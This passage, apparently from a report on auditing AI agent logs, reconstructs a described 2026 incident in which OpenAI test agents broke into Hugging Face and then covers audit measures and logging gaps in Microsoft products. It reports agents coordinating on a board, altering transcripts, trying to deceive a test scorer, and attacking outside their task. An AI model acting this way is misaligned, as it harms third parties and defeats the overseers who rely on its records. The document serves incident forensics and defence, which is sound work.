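A language model helped to detect the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model sorts security alerts to separate real signals from the daily noise, and the break-in became apparent only when several signals were considered together. By then the agents had spent part of a weekend moving through internal systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that earlier alerts had waited too long. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted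 sooner to prevent AI hack* reports OpenAI's later account that the agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face within 13 hours. An alert left from Saturday to Monday would come too late to stop an attack that fast.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs while stopping the attack. These logs were on an outside server that the agents had been using as a base. The staff worked out which commands and test submissions the logs represented, then matched them with Hugging Face's own platform logs.

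Two records of the same event are worth much more than one, because each can confirm or contradict the other. In general, an investigator who compares an agent's log with a platform's log can meet three situations:

| Agent's log | Platform's log | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a command | Contains the matching effect | The action happened and reached the platform |
| Contains a command | Contains nothing | The action failed, was aimed elsewhere, or escaped the platform's logging |
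| Contains nothing | Contains an effect | Part of the agent's log is missing, or somebody else was responsible |

The second situation must have been common here, because Fortune (2026) reported from the timeline that most of the recovered actions failed and led to nothing further. Hugging Face also had to separate real damage from decoy activity, which it could do only by checking what had changed on its own systems.

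The recovered record contains 17,613 actions, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters. At ten seconds each, the actions would take about 49 hours to read and the clusters about 17. Hugging Face's animated replay of the record, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, arranges the clusters into nine phases and two stages. A reader can start with the two stages and go down to a single command.

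The 17,613 actions are only those that Hugging Face recovered. They amount to about 25 for each of the 700 agents, which seems low for an attack that lasted days. An outside security team happened to have another partial record. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 544 files that the team's monitoring had catalogued from two public repositories where the agents stored working material. The team retrieved 510 of them. The upload times span eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8 percent of the attack. This third record is small, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI produced it, and its times come from a clock that the agents didn't control.

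### When the reader model refuses the evidence

Hugging Face used language models to read the log. It first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the requests contained large amounts of real attack commands. The providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The model helped rebuild the timeline, decrypt material and list the credentials the agents had touched. Hugging Face estimates the work took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, including working credentials, from leaving the company.

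A hosted model may handle a company's logs for months and then refuse them during an incident, when their content has changed. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model for in-house use before one happens. The invoice company's logs contain little that a filter would block, though it might block a fraudulent email with a malicious attachment.

The estimate of hours rather than days is Hugging Face's own, and nobody has published an independent check of how accurately GLM-5.2 read the log. Comparing its findings with the platform logs gives some protection against errors. For example, if it found that an agent had opened a particular dataset, the platform's access records for that dataset could confirm it.

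The reconstruction worked well for the questions that mattered most to Hugging Face. On 16 July the company was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data. Eleven days later it reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and some operational data about search queries. It had found no effect on other models, datasets or packages that customers use. A victim needs to know what the attacker touched, but not the attacker's reasons, to decide whom to warn and which credentials to replace.

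### How two companies found that they had the same incident

OpenAI held the other half of the evidence and didn't recognize it for a week after the attack ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, sets out the sequence:

- On 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it to ask whether OpenAI had been affected.
- On 19 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had attacked its own internal software and connected this with the cybersecurity tests. It began to revoke the credentials involved.
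- On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI then understood that both companies were investigating the same attack.

The credentials connected the two investigations because only they appeared in both sets of evidence. Companies whose agents cooperate can log each other's trace IDs, but an attacker's agent doesn't supply one. Investigators then need another value that both sides recorded, such as a credential, a network address or a file's fingerprint. In the invoice case, if another company reported a fraud involving the account ending in 7730, the finance director could search her own log for that number and find the payment within minutes.

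OpenAI also had not connected earlier warning signs within the company. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the internet. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points to the disclosure that a team had also seen agents exchanging messages on a board, but neither stopped the work nor reported it to more senior staff. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

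More logging wouldn't have helped much with the signals from May, since people had already seen the behaviour. Someone needed to receive the reports from different teams and be responsible for asking whether they were related.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They went to OpenAI's offices to find out how the agents had behaved, reasoned and cooperated. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth.

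They had planned one two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, partly to answer questions about how it had assembled the data, and again on 15 and 16 August, when it supplied a more complete set of transcripts. Without the later visits, they would have based their conclusions on a record with larger gaps.

They had two main sources. The first was a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had not planned for the agents to communicate, so the agents' own messages and files were the best record of how they coordinated. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and raw reasoning.

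The three investigators could not have read all this in six days, which gave them 18 working days between them. At ten seconds each, the messages alone would take one person 24 working days. The transcripts were far longer and would take 325 working days, even at two hours each. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents and used samples for some questions. For example, one agent had become a coordinator that handed out tasks, and they wanted to know how far its influence reached. They picked 30 agents at random and found that nine (30 percent) had at some point received a task that came from the coordinator, directly or through others. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 49 percent.

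The board also let them follow the attack as it spread. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 percent of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board in that period quickly joined in. Hugging Face couldn't have seen this from outside, and its summary refers throughout to "the agent", as did early news reports.

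The agents had altered parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, on a small scale in every case the investigators saw.

### Rebuilding times and measuring gaps

The times in the published charts were reconstructed, and Wijk and colleagues warn that they may contain small errors. An investigator who knows the order of events can often estimate a missing time, because it must fall between the times of the events before and after it.

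Suppose the invoice agent's harness had kept the order of its records R1 to R6 but lost their times. The company still has two other logs:

1. The mail server's log shows that the agent opened the supplier's email at 10:02:10.
2. The accounts system's log puts the change of bank details at 10:04:00, but its clock may be wrong.
3. The accounts system automatically sends a notice after every change. The mail server received this one at 10:03:20, so the change can't have happened later than that, and the accounts system's clock must be at least 40 seconds fast.
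4. The compaction, R4, came after the email and before the change. It therefore took place within a period of 70 seconds, between 10:02:10 and 10:03:20 on the mail server's clock.

This is precise enough for some purposes. For example, if a colleague remembers approving the change by phone and the phone company's record puts the call at 10:30, the approval came too late. But an investigator can't use it to order two events within the same 70 seconds, and shouldn't present the midpoint of that period as a measured time.

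Missing entries are harder to notice than missing times. Wijk and colleagues report that their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant messages and activity, and that the agents also used other, less important boards. Their charts include only agents that used the board at some point, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

An investigator with two overlapping records can use one to estimate how much is missing from the other. For example, they can draw 100 messages at random from the board and search the transcripts for the run that sent each one. If they find the runs for 95 of them, about 5 percent of the board's messages came from runs whose transcripts are missing, with a plausible range of 2 to 11 percent. The sample has to be random because the most prominent messages probably came from agents whose transcripts had already been collected. The estimate doesn't cover agents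 that read the board without writing to it, or messages on a different board.

Some gaps can't be closed this way. Many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators had identified, and the attack then lost much of its force. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended then. The runs might have used up their budgets, or something might have shut them down. They would know if the logs had recorded what ended each run.

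### Mistakes in the machine reading

Wijk and colleagues say the AI agents that did much of their reading were often unreliable. They found that the model that sorted messages into categories was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to deceive the test's automatic scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories in their chart. This made the chart less detailed but more accurate.

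The human investigators made mistakes too. The word "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly on the board and in the agents' reasoning, and the investigators at first thought it meant a phase of one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator. Misreading the name would make an instruction from one influential agent look like a reference to a shared plan. The agents had chosen their own names, whereas in an ordinary log entry the harness would have assigned the sender's identity.

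The agents used ordinary words such as "poisoned" with private meanings, and described risky experiments as helping the group. After many pages of this, a reader model could start to summarize events in the agents' terms, describing an attack on another company as "research". One precaution is to give the model a glossary that people have checked and ask it narrow questions, such as whether a message assigns a task, and to whom.

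OpenAI supplied the credits and unusually high usage limits for the analysis, so at least some of the reader models probably came from the developer whose models were under investigation. This raised the risk, mentioned earlier, of a reader favouring a related model. A second reader from another developer could have been used to test for this on a sample. The arrangement did have a practical advantage, because the raw reasoning is confidential and OpenAI might not have let it be sent to a competitor's service.

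### The same actions with two different motives

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the scorer worked, and less for answer keys.

The actions fit both accounts, because an agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for details of the scorer would open the same datasets. The transcripts show what the agents were looking for. Many had received tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and were already confident that no proper solution existed. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they looked for ways around that check.

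The investigators' account is stronger on this point. Reasoning text can be misleading, but here the agents' reasoning, their messages to one another and the tasks they took on all support that account. Hugging Face also described its own version as an inference.

The two reconstructions differ in which of the four meanings of "why" they could address:

| Meaning of "why" | Hugging Face, from outside | Wijk and colleagues, from inside |
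|---|---|---|
| Authority | It knew that it hadn't permitted the access, but not who had given the agents their task | OpenAI had set the task, and agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack fell outside it |
| Context | The recovered logs offered mainly commands and test submissions | Transcripts and messages gave much of what the agents had learned, with some gaps |
| Stated reason | It had to infer a motive from the actions | They had raw reasoning and messages between agents |
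| Cause | It could not test one | They found strong candidates, which only reruns could confirm |

The impossible tasks and the agents' false belief about the scorer are both possible causes of the attack. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never put the check in place, so agents could have passed with answers they had already found by improper means. If they had known this, they might have had no reason to attack anyone. To test this, researchers could rerun the agents in a sealed copy of the environment, telling one group how the scorer worked and leaving another to guess. Giving a third group only solvable tasks would help separate the two causes. The reruns would need many agents at once, because most of the agents in the attack joined it after meeting others on the board.

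The missing log field that hindered investigators most was probably the identity of the run behind each action. Without it, Hugging Face couldn't contact the operator, count the agents or find out which task they were working on. Hugging Face acknowledged in its 16 July disclosure that it didn't know which model was involved. OpenAI's investigators also lacked this field and had to work out which agent was which from names the agents had invented. Hugging Face had no way to add the field, because attackers don't identify themselves. OpenAI was better placed to do so, by recording which run made each connection to a shared or outside system, even for runs that weren't supposed to have such connections.

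### What the agreement left out

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation of itself, and its plans for preventing a repeat. The investigators therefore can't determine whether staff should have acted on the signals from May.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30, so some of the others appear as paraphrases. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside researchers affected some of their decisions about wording, though they stand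 by their findings. Their statement about the removals is fairly good evidence, since all three put their names to it, but readers cannot check the paraphrases against the originals.

The excluded matters appear mainly in OpenAI's August technical report. It covers the outage in early July, the activity against OpenAI's own systems, the company's response and its planned changes. Mowshowitz objects that the report quotes almost no reasoning from the models and none from employees, which makes its explanations hard to check. Wijk and colleagues didn't see the report before publication and didn't verify its claims.

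The four accounts of the attack counted by the news site Breached.Company, including one from the maker of the software through which the agents reached the internet, are less independent than the site suggests. It finds that they support each other on the technical facts, but Wijk and colleagues worked from data that OpenAI had collected, and OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report. Hugging Face's logs corroborate what happened on its systems, but they can't corroborate OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May and why they didn't intervene.

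## Testing the record before it is needed

The investigators of the July attack discovered what their records lacked only when they tried to use them. The invoice company can find such gaps earlier by treating some ordinary cases as if they were incidents and checking whether someone with only the record can explain them.

### A reconstruction exercise

The company could run the exercise like this:

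1. An organizer from outside the team that built the log picks 20 runs in which the agent changed a supplier's bank details. Eight are past cases. The other 12 are new runs in a test copy of the accounts system, and eight of those contain a planted fault.
2. Before anyone reads the record, the organizer writes down the correct answers from other sources, such as bank statements, the mailbox, the staff who handled the past cases and the list of planted faults. For the test runs, the organizer also keeps a separate copy of everything the harness sends to the model.
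3. A reader who hasn't seen the runs receives only the stored record. The reader can't open the mailbox or ask colleagues, because neither may be available three years later, and doesn't know how many runs are faulty.
4. The reader answers the same questions about each run and names the entry that supports each answer. "Not in the record" is an acceptable answer.
5. The organizer scores the answers and notes how long each one took.

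The results might look like these, which are invented:

| Question | Runs | Correct | "Not in the record" | Wrong | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which account did the agent pay? | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 minute |
| Which document did the new account number come from? | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 | 5 minutes |
| Who approved the change, if anyone? | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 3 minutes |
| Was the rule about bank details in the context at the update? | 12 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 12 minutes |

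The last question applies only to the test runs, because for past cases nobody has a separate copy of the context to check the answer against.

The four "not in the record" answers about approvals point to a missing field. Perhaps some managers approve changes by chat, and those approvals never reach the approval system. The seven wrong answers about the rule suggest a different problem. The reader may have found the rule in R1, where the harness loaded it, and overlooked the compaction that later removed it. If so, the answer was in the record but hard to see, and the company should change how it displays the record rather than what it logs. Wrong answers are the most worrying, because in a real incident nobody would have the organizer's list to correct them.

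A second reader should review some of the same runs. If only one reader fails, the cause may be that reader rather than the record.

The faults that Shah and Kathrotia planted are a useful starting list. They used six types, with 20 runs of each:

- instructions hidden in incoming text, with a false claim about their source
- constraints lost in compaction
- stored memories that lost the limits on their use
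- approvals reused after a rollback
- rollbacks that left old text in the server's cache
- helper agents that exceeded their permissions

In the test, some constraints should be lost through rewording. Without a model to compare meanings, Shah and Kathrotia's checks missed ten faulty runs, and all ten had lost a constraint this way.

Software did all the reading in their test, so the test doesn't show how well a person would do. The AgentStepper study described earlier comes closer to showing this, but it was designed to compare displays. Nian and colleagues note that a complete audit of a deployed system would require real violations with known answers, a full set of evidence and someone to evaluate it. The exercise above is a small version of such an audit.

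### Coverage, fidelity and three other measures

The exercise depends partly on the reader's skill, but Nian and colleagues also define measures that an engineer can compute by comparing the record with a list of what happened. The table below applies the first two measures to the original log of the fraudulent invoice run and to the linked records R1 to R6.

| Action | Fields needed to reconstruct it | In the original log | In the linked records |
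|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Tool, message, text returned | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Read invoice | Tool, file, text returned | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Update supplier | Tool, old account, new account | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Create payment | Tool, amount, receiving account, paying account | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Action coverage is the share of relevant actions for which the record has at least one field. Both logs have at least one field for each of the four actions, so both score 4/4 = 1.00.

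Record fidelity is the share of needed fields that survive, averaged over the actions the record covers. The original log scores (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.31, and the linked records score (1 + 1 + 1 + 3/4) ÷ 4 = 0.94. The original log has perfect coverage because it has an entry for every action, but its fidelity is low, and nobody can tell from those entries which account the agent paid.

The other three measures need a little more information about the run:

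- **Lifecycle coverage** is the share of the run's phases that a reader can identify from the record. This run had four phases: loading the rules, reading, compaction, and acting.
- **Decidable rules** is the share of the company's rules for which the record supports a verdict. Suppose there are four rules: use only permitted tools, change bank details only with an approval in the approval system, pay only the account on file, and pay suppliers only from the purchasing account.
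- **Complete responsibility chains** is the share of relevant actions that a reader can follow from the tool, through the agent, to the clerk who assigned the case.

| Measure | Original log | Linked records |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Record fidelity | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Lifecycle coverage | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Decidable rules | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Complete responsibility chains | 0/4 = 0.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

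The linked records lack only one field, the account the money came from. Its absence lowers their fidelity slightly, but it makes a quarter of the company's rules undecidable, for the reason given in Proposition 1. A company that checked only whether fidelity met a target of 0.9 would miss this.

Nian and colleagues add a second measure to lifecycle coverage because the share of phases identified doesn't show how large the gaps are. A record that identifies nine of ten phases may be missing one step or 1,000. Their "gap burden" adds up the steps, or the time, in the missing phases. For the original log it is two steps, R1 and R4. They also add a second measure for responsibility chains, which shows how much of the average chain is recorded. The original log scores zero on the first measure because it never reaches the clerk, but its average chain has two of the three links.

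None of these scores measures the agent's behaviour. The linked records are enough to determine whether the agent followed the approval rule, and it did not.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if its scores, including the level of protection against tampering, all meet thresholds the company sets. They give no guidance on choosing the thresholds. How a company averages its scores also matters, because a run with no relevant actions gets a coverage of 1.00 by convention. Suppose the agent changes bank details in 300 of the year's 100,000 runs and the log records none of these changes. Averaging their coverage across all runs gives 99.7 percent. Pooling the 300 changes gives the correct figure of zero.

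### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues also propose a one-page disclosure, the Auditability Card, for anyone who publishes or sells an agent system. It has six questions. The first five follow the five audit questions introduced earlier, and the sixth covers what happens when the log fails. They fill in a partial card for Aegis, their tool-call firewall, and the last column applies the same questions to the invoice agent with its linked records:

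| Question | Aegis | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls with arguments, output, time and policy decision | Tool calls and transfers into and out of the context; paying account missing |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls; no delegation chains | Loading, reading, compaction, acting, and approvals in the approval system |
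| Which rules can software check? | Configurable rules, with each decision stored beside the call | Three of four |
| How far back does responsibility go? | The immediate actor and session; only part of the chain behind them | To the clerk who assigned the case |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain | The same, with the latest hash held by the external auditor |
| What happens if the log is missing? | No built-in recovery | A second copy; without it, the contexts are lost |

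A buyer could learn more from this table than from a vendor's assurance that the product "has audit logs". Before the fraud, the card would have shown the finance director that her company's log contained no record of approvals.

The card's weakness is that the vendor fills it in and doesn't have to provide any evidence. Nian and colleagues suggest that agent frameworks could generate part of it automatically from their settings. But settings show what the software is supposed to log, and a buyer also needs to know whether it does.

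### Starting from the bank statement

An engineer who computes action coverage needs a list of everything the agent did, and the log can't supply it, because an action that the log missed won't be on the list. The company has to start with effects outside the log:

1. Get the bank's list of payments from the account the agent uses.
2. Pick 100 at random.
3. For each one, look for a log entry with the same amount, receiving account and date.
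4. Investigate every payment that has no entry.

Finding entries for all 100 random payments rules out loss rates above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. If the log randomly lost 3 percent of its entries, the chance that all 100 payments would have one is 0.97^100, or about 4.8 percent. At 100,000 payments a year, a 3 percent loss would be 3,000 missing entries. Ruling out loss rates above 1 percent takes 299 random payments with no missing entries, and ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

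By the same arithmetic, a reader who finds all eight planted faults in the reconstruction exercise could still have a true miss rate of up to 31 percent. The exercise is therefore better for exposing broken fields than for estimating error rates.

The company can avoid sampling if each log entry includes the bank's payment reference. Software can then match all 100,000 payments, and people need to check only the unmatched ones. Sampling remains useful for slower checks, such as whether the stored email is complete.

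Log entries also tend to go missing in batches, for example when a server is down. If the log lost one whole working day out of 250, a random sample of 100 payments from the year would have only about a one in three chance of including that day. Checking one payment from every day would be certain to find the gap.

The company can run similar checks against the accounts system's list of changes and the mail server's list of sent messages. Compaction has no effect outside the harness, so to test whether the log captures it, the company needs runs in which someone keeps a separate copy of the context.

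### Missing entries in two Microsoft products

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes an outside test of Microsoft's commercial tool for building agents. Microsoft's documentation listed the administrative changes it said the tool logs by default. The researchers created an agent, made several of those changes, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four kinds of change had no entry, including removing an agent's login requirement and switching off the recording of its conversations. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and stopped recording its conversations without either change appearing in the log.

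Microsoft reproduced the problem and had fixed it by October 2025. In November, Datadog Security Labs found that two of the four events were missing again, and in later tests they appeared only some of the time. Microsoft reported in March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce this. Datadog has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that monitors these logs, but Microsoft confirmed the original finding.

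A single test can easily miss an intermittent gap. If the software logs an event only half the time, one test has a 50 percent chance of passing, but the chance that ten tests all pass is about 1 in 1,000. The company should run each test several times and do so again after every update.

The second case involved the contents of an entry. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files, sometimes summarized a file without the audit log naming it, depending on how the user worded the request. He found this by accident while generating log entries to test one of his company's products, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. By design, Copilot's file access also doesn't appear among the user's ordinary file events, so no second entry recorded it.

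Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August 2025. It didn't issue a public vulnerability number, because it reserves those for cloud flaws it rates "critical", and it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher had raised the problem at a conference in August 2024, so some logs may have been incomplete for a year or more. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) retested a single request after the fix and found that the record listed the files. The fix can't add file names to older entries.

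A customer could have found this gap by asking Copilot to summarize ten test files in ten different ways and then searching the log for all ten file names.

### What is known about other agents

These two cases came to light because outsiders tested the logs. For most products, the only public evidence is what the developer has published. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the latest edition, reviewed the documentation of 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025:

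| What users can see of a run | Agents |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 of 30 |
| Summarized reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 of 30 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 of 30 |

For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs. They didn't test any of the products, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries, so some agents may have better logs than the researchers reported. A trace shown on a user's screen also may not be stored.

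Staufer and colleagues also looked at whether websites can recognize a visiting agent, which matters to anyone comparing an agent's log with another company's. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from.

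Nian and colleagues looked at program code instead. Their scanner, Agent Audit, reported 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects and classed 269 of them as critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They acknowledge that these results measure security, not auditability, but argue that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the number of findings doesn't show whether a project keeps a log or how good the log is.

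The count is also uncertain. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms. Most of those concerned permissions that OpenClaw grants to its extensions on purpose, so the false alarm rate may not apply to the six projects.

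### Scoring answers about the cause

None of these five measures tests whether readers correctly identify the cause of an action, so a log could score 1.00 on all of them while every reader gets the cause wrong. Fidelity, for example, counts a field as present even if its contents are false, so an invented reason scores as well as a true one.

The reconstruction exercise could include the question "Why did the agent change the account?", but the organizer may not know the answer either. Suppose the organizer plants a line in the email claiming that finance has confirmed the new account, the agent pays that account, and the reader concludes that this line caused the payment. The organizer knows that the line was there but not whether it made a difference, because the agent might have paid the new account anyway.

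Before the exercise begins, the organizer can check this with the replay tests described earlier. If the agent pays the new account equally often with and without the line, the organizer should mark the answer "the planted line" as wrong.
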